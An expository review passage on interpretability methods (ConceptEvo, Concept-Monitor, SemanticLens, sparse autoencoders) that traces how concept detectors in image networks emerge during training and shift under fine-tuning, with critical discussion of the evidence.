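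The space starts from a base model, a fully trained image classifier such as VGG-19. For each of its neurons, ConceptEvo finds the ten images that activate it most and then samples pairs of neurons that have some of these images in common. The more images two neurons share, the more often they appear as a pair. Each neuron *n* has a position **v**ₙ, and the training procedure minimises the following sum over all sampled pairs (*n*, *m*):

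−log σ(**v**ₙ·**v**ₘ) − Σ log[1 − σ(**v**ₙ·**v**ₖ)] − Σ log[1 − σ(**v**ₘ·**v**ₖ)]

The function σ converts a dot product into a number between 0 and 1, and *k* runs over three neurons chosen at random for each pair. The first term pulls together neurons that share images, and the other two push random neurons apart.

ConceptEvo uses the images to position neurons from other networks. It gives every image a position and adjusts these positions until the average over each base neuron's ten images is as close as possible to that neuron. It then places a neuron from any other network, or from an earlier snapshot, at the average position of its own top images. An InceptionV3 neuron with much the same top images as a car-wheel neuron in the base model therefore ends up near that neuron.

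An image has a direct position only if it is in the top ten of some base neuron. Park and colleagues use a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images, because a smaller set makes it more likely that two networks share top images. When none of a neuron's top images has a direct position, ConceptEvo uses indirect positions, which are close together for images that strongly activate some of the same base neurons. Every neuron thus gets a position, but if the base model responds to two kinds of image in the same way, a newer network's detectors for them will appear to be the same.

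### The intruder test

Park and colleagues tested the space with 260 online workers. Each task showed six neurons, each represented by nine image patches. Five of the neurons came from one cluster in the space, and the sixth was a random intruder. Participants did not know there might be an intruder. They selected all the neurons that seemed similar and described the concept those neurons shared.

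The researchers scored the selections by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of cluster members from intruders. The AUC was 0.90 for clusters within the base model and 0.86 for clusters that mixed different models and training stages. Projecting other networks into the space therefore makes the clusters only slightly less coherent.

The descriptions show a similar pattern. On a measure of how close two phrases are in meaning, different people's descriptions of the same cluster averaged 0.40 within the base model and 0.38 across models and stages. Groups the researchers assembled by hand scored 0.455, and random pairs of descriptions scored 0.28.

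However, a random intruder is fairly easy to spot. A cluster that mixes neurons for dogs' faces with neurons for dogs' legs could pass the test if the intruder responds to buildings. The test therefore supports broad comparisons, such as whether two networks both have neurons for dogs, but not the claim that neighbouring neurons do the same thing.

### Concept-Monitor and its anchor distance

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, point out two drawbacks of ConceptEvo. Researchers must retrain its space if they change the base model or the probe dataset, and people must inspect the neurons to learn what they respond to. Concept-Monitor instead uses a pretrained text encoder, such as CLIP's, to place neurons in the same space as words.

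A labelling method such as CLIP-Dissect or Network Dissection first gives the neuron a score *s*ᵢ for each word *w*ᵢ. If *f*(*w*ᵢ) is the position of the word in the encoder's space, the position of the neuron is

*u* = Σ λᵢ *f*(*w*ᵢ), with λᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

The weights λᵢ add up to 1, and lowering the constant *T* shifts weight toward the highest scores. With scores of 0.3 for "bed", 0.2 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "lamp", and *T* = 0.1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With *T* = 0.01, "bed" has almost all the weight.

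Because words and neurons are in the same space, Concept-Monitor can measure how well a layer covers a list of concepts. For a list *A* of words *a*ᵢ, called anchors, the anchor distance is

*d* = (1/|*A*|) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*u*ⱼ − *f*(*a*ᵢ)‖

One measure is the average distance from each anchor, usually a Broden label, to its nearest neuron. A low value means that most concepts have a neuron nearby. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average was 0.38 after normal training and 0.47 when the learning rate, the size of the weight adjustments, was too high.

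Like the number of unique detectors, the anchor distance gives a layer no more credit for ten identical dog neurons than for one. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a score to pass a cut-off. But it favours wide layers, because an extra neuron can lower the nearest distance but never raise it. A layer can also get partial credit for a concept it doesn't detect, since a good sofa neuron is probably not far from the word "bed". Like the detector counts, the measure ignores anything missing from the word list.

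### Comparing models with SemanticLens

A team at Fraunhofer HHI and other Berlin institutions published SemanticLens in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes how the method takes the images that activate a unit most, usually 30, and crops them to the relevant region. It then averages their embeddings in an existing foundation model, such as CLIP, to get the unit's position. The method needs no base model of its own and no word list. ConceptEvo also averages image positions, but those in SemanticLens come from a model trained on a much broader range of images.

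To compare network M with network N, SemanticLens finds the most similar unit in N for each unit in M and averages these similarities. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two units' position vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The score can change when M and N are swapped. Suppose M has one unit for dogs and one for cars, and N has the same two plus one for lamps. If the three concepts have no similarity to one another, the score from M to N is 1, but the score from N to M is 2/3. A large difference between the two scores can therefore show that one network covers the other's concepts and more.

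The team compared two ResNet-50s, one of which had been trained more extensively and was more accurate. Both had units for birds, but the more accurate network had more specific units, such as ones for the fur of particular dogs. The less accurate network used the same unit to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats resemble mops, while the more accurate network had a separate unit for Komondors. A count based on Broden's single label for dogs could easily miss this difference.

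Two units can have similar positions in the foundation model's space but different functions. Zebra stripes and the stripes of a striped fish are close together in that space, but a classifier needs to tell the two animals apart. SemanticLens, like ConceptEvo and Concept-Monitor, also represents each unit by an average, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars ends up somewhere between the two, and its nearest neighbours may have nothing to do with either. Correlation matching avoids this error because it compares the units' full activation patterns, but it finds a match for such a unit only if the other network has a unit that combines the same concepts.

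## How concept detectors appear during training

Any method that labels or matches the units of a finished network also works on snapshots saved during training, so researchers can use it to follow a single network as it learns. Studies of image networks agree that much of the range of concepts a layer detects appears early in training, but they differ on whether units detect textures before they detect objects.

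### AlexNet on Places205

Zhou and colleagues ran Network Dissection on snapshots of their baseline AlexNet. Object and part detectors begin to appear in conv5 at about 10,000 iterations. By then the network has processed 2.56 million images, at 256 per iteration, which is slightly more than one pass through Places205. The normal run is 300,000 iterations, or 32 passes, so these detectors begin to appear about a thirtieth of the way through training.

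In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba plot the number of unique detectors in each of Broden's six categories over training, and plot the network's accuracy underneath. The time axis is logarithmic, so the first 1,000 iterations take up as much space as the next 999,000.

Zhou and colleagues also continued training far beyond its normal end. The first published curve stops at 2.4 million iterations and the journal version at 3 million, about 320 passes through the data. They plot the extra training but draw no conclusions from it.

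Zhou and colleagues also followed six individual units. Unit 138 starts to detect snowy mountains by iteration 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass. Units 74 and 108 both detect roads at first, but unit 74 later switches to cars and unit 108 to airplanes. Cars are usually found on roads and airplanes on runways, so these units may have switched from detecting an object's surroundings to detecting the object itself. Broden's object category includes roads, cars and airplanes, so these switches don't change the number of object detectors.

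The team found no evidence that units move between categories during training. Conv5 units did not become texture or material detectors before they became object or part detectors.

### ResNet-18 on Places365

Khan and colleagues came to a different conclusion with Concept-Monitor. They trained a ResNet-18 for 40 epochs, or passes through the data, using only 1,000 images from each Places365 category to save time. The network reached 47.5% accuracy. They show snapshots from after the first epoch, after the eleventh (which they number 10), and at the end of training. They labeled the units using CLIP-Dissect with Broden's images and concepts.

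After the first epoch, the units in layer 4, the last convolutional stage, respond to lines, patterns and textures. In Concept-Monitor's shared space they cluster around the word "texture", and none has an object or scene label until the later snapshots. Layers 2 and 3 have a larger share of texture and colour units than layer 4.

Most of the change happens early. Khan and colleagues tracked three units, and after the first epoch unit 168 had the label "zigzagged". By the second snapshot, units 168 and 114 had reached positions they kept for the rest of training.

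ConceptEvo reports similar timing in VGG16 trained on ImageNet. Park and colleagues measured the diversity of a network's concepts by differential entropy, which is higher when the units are spread more widely over a two-dimensional map of the shared space. Stretching the map by a factor of *k* in both directions raises their measure by ln *k*. In a healthy training run, the measure rose from 1.10 at epoch 0 to 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21 and 2.09 at epoch 207.

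The total rise of 0.99 is equivalent to stretching the map about 2.7 times. Four fifths of the rise came by epoch 5, when the network classified only about a quarter of its training images correctly, so the units had mostly spread out long before the network became accurate. Because the map distorts distances, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### What early units respond to

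The machine interpretability score estimates how well people would do in the two-choice test, and it doesn't depend on a list of concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the score after each one. The average score rose sharply in the first epoch, to about 0.93, and then declined for the rest of training as accuracy improved. Most of the initial rise came from the later layers, and the early layers didn't improve at first.

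Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes because these quickly improve its performance somewhat. For example, a mostly blue image is more likely to show a fish. More complex detectors, which people find harder to understand, then replace the simple ones.

The top images of some units fit this explanation. They share an obvious visual feature after the first epoch and have less in common after the last. But the team chose units whose scores had dropped especially far, so these examples don't show what a typical unit does. A unit also scores higher when its top images look alike, and a set of blue photographs may look more alike than a set of chairs, so scores could fall even while units come to match object categories better.

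Some units seem to respond to simple concepts even before training. The untrained ResNet-50 scores above chance, and its units depend heavily on colour. Khan and colleagues found similar evidence in a pruning experiment. They repeatedly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, removed 40% of its weights, and reset the rest to their random starting values. As they repeated this, more units in layer 4 matched concepts after the reset, including simple ones such as colours.

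Training still affected the reset network by determining which weights were removed, but the remaining weights had their original random values. A colour label on a very early snapshot is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to detect that colour.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, measured shape and texture without naming any concepts. They redrew photographs with the surface patterns of other images to make pairs that share a shape (the same photograph with different patterns) and pairs that share a texture (different photographs with the same pattern). For each unit, they calculated how strongly its activations correlate across each kind of pair. They then added up the correlations in a layer and converted the totals into shares of its units for shape, texture and everything else.

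Across 18 snapshots of a ResNet-50 taken between epochs 0 and 90, the last stage's texture share fell and its shape share rose. The shape share rose only slightly in the stage before it. Islam and colleagues conclude that the network learned most of its information about shape in the first few epochs.

At the end of training, texture still had a share equivalent to 692 of the last stage's 2,048 units, compared with 349 for shape. The shares have to add up to the whole layer, so a stronger response to shape lowers the texture share even if the response to texture stays the same. The result supports a gradual shift in the layer, but it doesn't show individual units changing from texture to shape.

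### Whether textures come before objects

The ResNet results all suggest that simple patterns are more prominent early in training, but Zhou and colleagues found no texture stage in AlexNet. Their study differs from Khan and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network and layer | AlexNet, conv5 | ResNet-18, layer 4 |
| Training images | 2.4 million | 365,000 |
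| Earliest stage described | Iteration 2,446, for one unit | About iteration 1,400 |
| Labelling method | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
| Condition for a match | IoU above 0.04 | CLIP-Dissect score above a cut-off |

Both studies examined the last convolutional layers, so layer position is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The architecture might, because ResNet-18 is deeper and uses batch normalization, which greatly reduced the number of unique detectors when Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet.

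With 256 images per iteration, the first two snapshots of the ResNet-18 fall at about 1,400 and 15,700 iterations. AlexNet's object detectors begin to appear at about 10,000. Iterations in different architectures are only roughly comparable, but both studies are consistent with a layer having few object detectors at iteration 1,400 and more by iteration 15,700. The studies do disagree about what units respond to before they become object detectors.

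The two labelling methods could label the same unit differently even in the same snapshot. CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activation over the whole image. Broden's texture photographs fill the frame with a pattern, so a unit that responds a little to many kinds of pattern may have a higher average for these photographs than for a photograph of a small object. This could make early units look more like texture detectors than they are.

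Network Dissection can miss a stage in which a unit weakly detects a texture. If a unit's best match is first a texture with an IoU of 0.03 and later cars with an IoU of 0.05, only the second match passes the cut-off, so the unit appears to go directly from no concept to an object. Colours are even easier to miss because their IoU has a low ceiling.

Network Dissection can find texture units, though. Islam and colleagues used it to count 499 of them in the last stage of a trained ResNet-50. If AlexNet had a large group of strong texture detectors early in training, the method should have found them.

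A unit with an object label can also be a simple colour or texture detector. A road or a snowy slope is often a large area of fairly uniform colour, so a unit early in training might match "road" by responding to smooth grey surfaces. If so, when its label later changes to "car", the unit has gone from detecting a texture to detecting an object, even though both labels are in the object category.

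Khan and colleagues repeated their analysis with Network Dissection and report that their observations held, with the same three units starting in one cluster and then moving apart. But units in a cluster don't necessarily detect textures. Concept-Monitor places each unit at a weighted average of all the words on its list. When no word has a high score, the weights are nearly equal, so any such unit ends up near the middle.

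IoU scores are low enough for this to matter. With *T* = 0.01, as in the main experiment, if a unit has an IoU of 0.04 for one Broden concept and zero for the other 1,196, the weight of the matching concept is only *e*⁴/(*e*⁴ + 1,196), or about 4%. With an IoU of 0.2, it is almost 100%. If the repetition used the same *T*, units with weak matches would start close together whatever they detect, and move apart as their matches improve.

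The label of one tracked unit also depends on the method. CLIP-Dissect keeps unit 373 in the texture category throughout training, while Network Dissection labels it "amphitheatre" at the end of training. Khan and colleagues tested different cut-offs for CLIP-Dissect but report the results only for the final snapshot, so the test doesn't show whether the absence of object detectors after the first epoch depends on the cut-off.

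Another difficulty is that it is hard to tell from the number of detectors in a category how any one unit changed. For example, a layer of 100 units might have 40 texture detectors early in training and 40 object detectors at the end. These totals would be the same whether the same 40 units changed from textures to objects, or the texture detectors lost their concepts while 40 other units, which matched nothing at first, became object detectors.

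Zhou and colleagues' conclusion is about how individual units change during training, while most of the evidence for an early texture stage is about whole layers: the categories in Khan and colleagues' snapshots, the average machine score, and the shares of shape and texture. Both could be right if simple patterns dominate the layer at first but most object detectors develop from units that had no clear concept.

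An experiment to settle this would use the same network, training images and random starting weights for both labelling methods. It would need closely spaced snapshots, perhaps every 200 iterations up to iteration 20,000, and the same probe images and concepts throughout. Researchers could then check the earlier labels of every unit that ends up as an object detector, at several cut-offs.

Researchers would also need to compare the units that become object detectors with the rest of the layer. If 40% of all units detect textures at some early point in training, about 40% of the future object detectors should do so by chance. Only a clearly higher share would suggest that detecting a texture is a usual step towards detecting an object. Repeating the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, using several sets of starting weights for each, would show whether the answer depends on the architecture.

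So far, there is fairly good evidence, at least for ResNets, that simple patterns are more prominent in the last layers early in training, but only weak evidence that individual units typically turn from texture detectors into object detectors.

### High learning rates

Too high a learning rate can make training fail. Khan and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 3% accuracy when trained at a fixed high rate. Its units spread out much less than in normal training, and the average distance from a Broden concept to the nearest unit ended at 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the normal run. Across repeated normal runs, this distance averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the difference is much larger than the usual variation.

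Park and colleagues trained three networks with learning rates between 5 and 33 times the recommended values.

| Network | Learning rate (recommended) | Concept diversity at each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 1.89 at 3, 1.48 at 12, −1.80 at 13 and 14 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 1.83 at 13, 1.64 at 14, 1.59 at 15, 1.52 at 16 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 1.82 at 4, 1.32 at 70, 1.54 at 71, 1.80 at 100 |

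VGG16's diversity fell from 1.89 to −1.80, which is equivalent to shrinking the map of its units by a factor of about 40. Almost all the units in its last convolutional layer came to respond mainly to image backgrounds, and another 40 epochs of training did not restore the lost concepts. In ConvNeXt, more than 30% of the units in the last convolutional layer became background detectors. InceptionV3 lost much of its accuracy by epoch 70 but regained it within a few epochs, and its diversity also recovered.

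Park and colleagues suggest that InceptionV3 recovered because it still had many concepts at its lowest point, and that developers could use concept diversity to decide whether to stop a failing run. The figures support this only for extreme cases such as VGG16. InceptionV3's lowest value, 1.32, is below ConvNeXt's 1.52 at epoch 16, yet they consider ConvNeXt unlikely to recover. The values may not be comparable across architectures. A useful warning would also have to appear before accuracy drops, because developers already monitor accuracy. Park and colleagues report signs of trouble in VGG16 before its accuracy reached zero, but three failing networks are too few to tell how reliable these signs are.

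Failed runs also don't show whether losing concepts causes poor accuracy or whether the high learning rate causes both. Khan and colleagues tried to increase diversity directly by adding the anchor distance to the error that training minimises. In ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 47.5% to 48.3% and the number of units with a clear concept from 106 to 148.

ResNet-50's anchor distance also improved, from 0.31 to 0.27, but its accuracy barely changed, and the number of units with a clear concept fell from 544 to 361. So a layer can cover the list of concepts better with fewer clear detectors. ResNet-18's gain might come from something useful the network learned from CLIP rather than from diversity itself, because the added term compares the network's activations with CLIP's outputs for the same images.

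### Overfitting

A network overfits when it does well on its training images but poorly on new ones. Park and colleagues made VGG16 overfit by removing dropout, and ConvNeXt by turning off weight decay, which discourages large weights. After about 30 epochs, VGG16 classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 37% of the test images. For ConvNeXt, the figures were 94% and 57%.

The team then measured how far the average unit moved in the shared space while training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50%, and from about 50% to 75%. The distances below are in units of 0.0001.

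| Network | Training accuracy | Healthy run | Overfitted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% to 50% | 2.08 | 1.94 |
| VGG16 | 50% to 75% | 2.90 | 1.76 |
| ConvNeXt | 25% to 50% | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| ConvNeXt | 50% to 75% | 1.33 | 1.27 |

Units in the overfitted networks moved less in every case, but only the second VGG16 difference is large, at 39%. The ConvNeXt differences are 1% and 5%, and without repeated runs there is no way to tell whether they exceed normal variation.

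The overfitted network gained the same training accuracy as the healthy VGG16 with less change in its concepts, which would make sense if it was partly memorising individual images. Park and colleagues describe this as slower evolution of concepts, but the overfitted network's units probably moved further per epoch. It had passed 75% training accuracy well before epoch 30, whereas the healthy network took from epoch 21 to epoch 207 to go from 50% to 75%.

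### Adversarial training

People can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to such changes by including altered images in its training. Khan and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with one trained normally. They trained both for 40 epochs, and the alterations changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

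The normal network correctly classified 94.3% of unaltered images but almost none of the altered ones. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 83.4% of unaltered images and 50.0% of altered ones.

At the end of training, layer 4 of the adversarially trained network had 30 colour detectors, compared with two in the normal network, and fewer units for objects, scenes and parts. The two networks had detected more similar types of concept early in training, and began to diverge after epoch 5. The normal network also developed many detectors for the classes it had to recognise, with 15 units for dogs (compared with one in the adversarially trained network), 11 for cars (compared with three) and 10 for cats (compared with three). Many of the normal network's class detectors were present by epoch 10.

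Khan and colleagues suggest that object detectors often rely on fine detail, which small pixel changes can disrupt, while colours are harder to disrupt. They saw the same pattern in several trained models. However, the adversarially trained network was also less accurate on normal images, so some of its colour detectors might be typical of a network at that level of accuracy. Comparing it with a snapshot of the normal network from earlier in training, when that network was also about 83% accurate, would help separate the two explanations.

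## How fine-tuning on new data changes concept detectors

During fine-tuning, some of a network's existing concept detectors keep responding to the same concept, and others come to respond to something else. In the best-documented case, an AlexNet switched between object and scene images, about half of the units kept their label. Later studies fine-tuned networks on images less like their original training data, such as satellite photographs, blood cells and eye scans.

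### From ImageNet to Places and back

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. Of the 256 conv5 units in each network, 139 (54%) kept their concept in the first and 135 (53%) in the second.

Chance can't explain this much agreement. If the old and new labels were unrelated, the expected share of matches could not exceed the share of units with the most common label. Even if that label were "dog" and a tenth of the units had it, we would expect at most 10% of the labels to match. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this reuse is why fine-tuning takes less time than training from scratch.

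They also sorted the 117 units that changed from ImageNet to Places by how the old and new concepts were similar. The concepts had a similar shape in 47 units, a similar texture in 31, and similar colours in 18. In 13 they were similar types of object, and in the other eight they had no clear similarity. Most of the changed units seem to have moved to something that looks like their old concept. But Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they judged similarity, or how often two randomly chosen concepts would count as similar. Shape and colour are such broad criteria that many random pairs might meet them.

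Some of the changes in individual units are easy to understand. When the ImageNet network was fine-tuned on Places, units 136 and 144 changed from detecting dogs to detecting horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures and corrals. When the Places network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors, as expected given ImageNet's many dog breeds. One of these, unit 132, switched from hair to dogs early in fine-tuning.

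Unit 15 detected white dogs at first, and its label then changed to "white", "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". White fur and falling water are both bright and irregular, so the unit may have responded to much the same pattern throughout, even though the best available label changed.

The number of different objects with a detector first fell and then kept rising during fine-tuning on Places, and fell slowly during fine-tuning on ImageNet. The eventual rise and the fall match the difference between networks trained from scratch on the two datasets. In the slides *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues count detectors for 40 different objects in an AlexNet trained on Places and 21 in one trained on ImageNet.

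The dip may have occurred because other units went through stages like unit 15's, which didn't count as an object detector while its label was a colour or a texture. The slow fall in the other direction could come from units turning into dog detectors. If a lamp unit and a bed unit both start detecting dogs, the layer can lose two objects and gain at most one.

### What counts as keeping a concept

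Network Dissection labels each unit with only the concept that has the highest IoU, so a tiny change in IoU can make a unit appear to detect a new concept. Suppose a unit has an IoU of 0.081 for dogs and 0.079 for horses. If fine-tuning reverses these two numbers, the label changes from "dog" to "horse", although the unit responds to almost the same things as before. Some units do respond to both animals, including one that Zhou and colleagues show in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365.

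Comparing labels can also miss real changes. A unit whose IoU for dogs falls from 0.20 to 0.05 keeps the label "dog" if no other concept scores higher, so it counts as unchanged even though it has become a much worse dog detector. Because Broden has a single label for dogs, the comparison also misses any switch from one breed to another.

Weak labels are a further problem. The tally of 139 units that kept their concept and 117 that changed covers all 256 units, so it must include some that are not detectors. In the Places205 AlexNet, only 99 units passed the cut-off of 0.04. If the fine-tuned networks were similar, more than half of the units in the tally matched even their best concept too poorly to count as detectors, and such weak matches probably change easily.

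The true share of detectors that survive could therefore be higher or lower than 54%. Comparing two late snapshots from ordinary training on unchanged data would show how often labels change without fine-tuning. Reporting each unit's scores for both its old and new concepts would also help.

### Retinas, birds and blood cells

Khan and colleagues used Concept-Monitor to study a larger change in subject matter. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34 to recognise diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. The network reached 72.8% accuracy. They labelled the units in layer 4 at epochs 0, 5 and 29, using Broden's images and concepts.

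At first, the units detected a variety of concepts, including many objects. During fine-tuning, the shares of object and scene detectors fell, while those of texture and material detectors stayed the same or rose. By epoch 29, most of the units with a clear concept detected textures. Khan and colleagues think this happened because dots and textures in the retinal photographs are important signs of the disease.

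The average distance between two units in Concept-Monitor's space also fell by about 1%, from 0.735 to 0.726, which is small compared with the shift in categories. Unlike the AlexNet study, the retinal study reports only totals for the layer, so it is unclear how many object detectors became texture detectors.

Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned the supervised transformer, DINOv2 and CLIP on two datasets, one of photographs of 200 bird species and the other of microscope images of eight types of blood cell. On average, the fine-tuned transformers had fewer different concepts in their late layers than the originals. Because the cut-off is each layer's average score, this probably means that more neurons shared a label, not that fewer neurons had one.

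Fine-tuning on blood cells raised the shares of colours and textures and lowered those of objects, activities, and natural things such as animals and plants. Fine-tuning on birds also raised the share of colours, but the share of natural things grew only a little on average, with most of that growth in CLIP's late layers. DINOv2 and the supervised transformer hardly changed on birds, perhaps because they could already tell animals apart well. Accuracy on birds was 87% for DINOv2, 84% for the supervised transformer, and 80% for CLIP.

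DINOv2's categories changed least overall, but on blood cells it too shifted strongly towards colours and textures. Its stability on birds is partly due to the study's use of category totals, which would not change if a neuron went from detecting "dog" to detecting "sparrow", since both are natural things.

Differences in learning rate don't explain why some models changed more than others on birds. A higher rate changes the weights faster, so it could also influence how much a model changes. Dorszewski and colleagues chose the rate for each model separately. But CLIP changed far more than DINOv2 at the same low rate, and the supervised transformer hardly changed at a rate ten times higher.

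All the models changed more when fine-tuned on blood cells than on birds, and Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that data further from the original training data causes larger shifts. The number of classes could also explain the difference, because a network that has to separate eight types of cell may need fewer concepts than one that has to separate 200 species. Fine-tuning on only eight bird species would help distinguish the two explanations.

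### Whether adapting CLIP adds features

A network can get better at a task while detecting the same concepts, if it learns to connect them to the right classes. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, tested whether CLIP improves this way. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names. It could improve because its image encoder detects more of the relevant features, or because the same features become associated with different classes.

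To tell these apart, the team built PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features. They trained it on the output of the second-to-last block of CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet photographs. PatchSAE gives a separate set of activations for each of an image's 196 patches, which shows where in the image each feature is active.

They then compared the original CLIP with versions adapted by MaPLe, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. MaPLe adds a few tokens to the inputs of the image and text encoders and to their first few layers, and trains only these additions. For each of 11 datasets, MaPLe trained on a few examples from half of the classes, and the other half served as unfamiliar classes for testing.

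For each class, Lim and colleagues ranked the features by the number of patches in which they were active. A feature counts as gained if it was below about the top 100 before adaptation and within about the top 50 afterwards, and as lost if the reverse happened. The gap between the two limits keeps near-ties from counting as changes, but it also hides moderate changes. The table shows five of the datasets, for the classes that MaPLe trained on. Lim and colleagues normalise the feature counts, so the proportions matter more than the numbers.

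| Dataset | Features kept | Lost | Gained | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 21.7% | 31.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

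For flowers, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points, while the most active features stayed practically the same. On the flower classes that MaPLe was not trained on, accuracy fell slightly, from 69.3% to 68.4%. If the image encoder had become better at representing flowers in general, accuracy on these classes should have risen too.

Lim and colleagues also limited both models to a small number of features by setting all others to zero. With the same number of features, the adapted model classified images more accurately than the original. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from new connections between existing features and classes.

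EuroSAT is the main exception. Of the features that were highly active after adaptation, 37% were gained (4.1 of 11.0), compared with 16% for DTD and about 0.1% for Flowers102. In one EuroSAT class, the gained features were specific to the class, the lost ones were irrelevant to it, and general aerial-view features stayed active. EuroSAT's larger share of gained features fits the pattern Dorszewski and colleagues found with blood cells, since satellite photographs differ more from CLIP's usual images than flowers do.

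Even here, a "gained" feature is an old CLIP feature that became active. The dictionary comes from the original CLIP, so it has no entry for anything that CLIP never represented. As a check, Lim and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the model adapted to ImageNet and got similar results when they limited the features, but few features had changed in that model.

### When fine-tuning changes the weights

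MaPLe's frozen weights also make large changes less likely. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) let training adjust the image encoder and found a very different result. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on the final output of the original encoder, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, and applied the same dictionary to the fine-tuned encoder's output.

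They measured overlap as the share of active features that the original and fine-tuned models have in common for an image. They also measured the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary fails to explain, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than always using the average activation.

| Model | Overlap with the original | Unexplained variation | ImageNet accuracy |
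|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 68.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.19 | 1.28 | 81.3% |
| Penalty on all changes to the output | 0.67 | 0.23 | 82.8% |
| SAE-FT | 0.78 | 0.25 | 82.9% |

Morelli and colleagues' own method, SAE-FT, penalises changes during fine-tuning that the dictionary can't express. It also penalises activating features that were inactive for the same image in the original model. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker without a penalty. For example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, although its features for both were active. After SAE-FT, the pirate ship feature was stronger than the schooner feature, and the model classified the image correctly.

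The methods in the last two rows both penalise change, so their high overlap is expected. But these models were at least as accurate as the one with ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP can therefore become more accurate on ImageNet while keeping most of its active features, even though ordinary fine-tuning doesn't keep them.

Morelli and colleagues' measurements don't establish their claim that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the concepts. With unexplained variation of 1.28, the old dictionary describes the new activations worse than a constant would, so its list of active features means little. Even a harmless rotation of the activations would make the dictionary fail. The change here goes beyond a rotation, since a similarity measure that rotations leave at 1 fell to 0.40, but the fine-tuned model could still represent many of the same concepts in other directions. Training one dictionary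 on both models, as researchers do with crosscoders for fine-tuned language models, would be a fairer test.

There is direct evidence that a concept can survive fine-tuning but be represented by a new direction. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a DINOv3 model fine-tuned to recognise individual gorillas. Fine-tuning made the model's representations of the same gorilla more similar and those of different gorillas less similar, without any labels for sex or age. In each layer, they trained a simple classifier to find a direction that separates males from females, then tested it on gorillas that were not used to train the classifier or fine-tune the model.

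The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.91, and one trained on the original DINOv3 did about as well, so fine-tuning didn't create the distinction. It did change the direction, and the cosine between the original and fine-tuned directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Even 0.25 is well above chance, since two random directions in a layer of 768 units usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. A classifier trained on one model also worked on the other in most layers, but less well near the output. The results for age were broadly similar.

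This may help reconcile the two CLIP studies. Morelli and colleagues examined the final output, where the gorilla model changed most, while Lim and colleagues looked one block earlier. But the main difference is probably that only one method changed the encoder's weights. The AlexNet study also examined a layer before the last, conv5, and the three layers after it can take over part of the adjustment to a new task.

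When the new task resembles the old one, there is better evidence that networks reuse their concept detectors than that they replace them. Many AlexNet units kept their labels, CLIP learned new flower classes with its existing features, and Morelli and colleagues still saw an improvement on ImageNet despite the penalties in their experiment. More changed with satellite photographs and blood cells. But the tools in those studies take their concepts from everyday images and words or from the original model, so it is hard to use them to show that a network has learned something entirely new.

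### Whether everyday images can show medical concepts

If fine-tuning turns a unit into a detector for tiny bleeds in the retina, Network Dissection has no retinal images in Broden to test it on. It will still mark the unit as active at 0.5% of the locations in Broden's photographs, possibly those that look most like small dark spots. The unit could then get the label "dotted", or no label if the match is too weak. CLIP-Dissect has a similar problem because it labels a unit by the 100 probe images that activate it most, whatever they show.

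Khan and colleagues' new texture detectors could therefore detect textures in general, or they could detect signs of disease and happen to respond to textures in everyday photographs. The same doubt applies to the loss of concepts in the blood cell models. Two neurons that respond to different kinds of white blood cell might both get the label "purple", which would lower the count of different concepts even if the network had become better at telling the cells apart.

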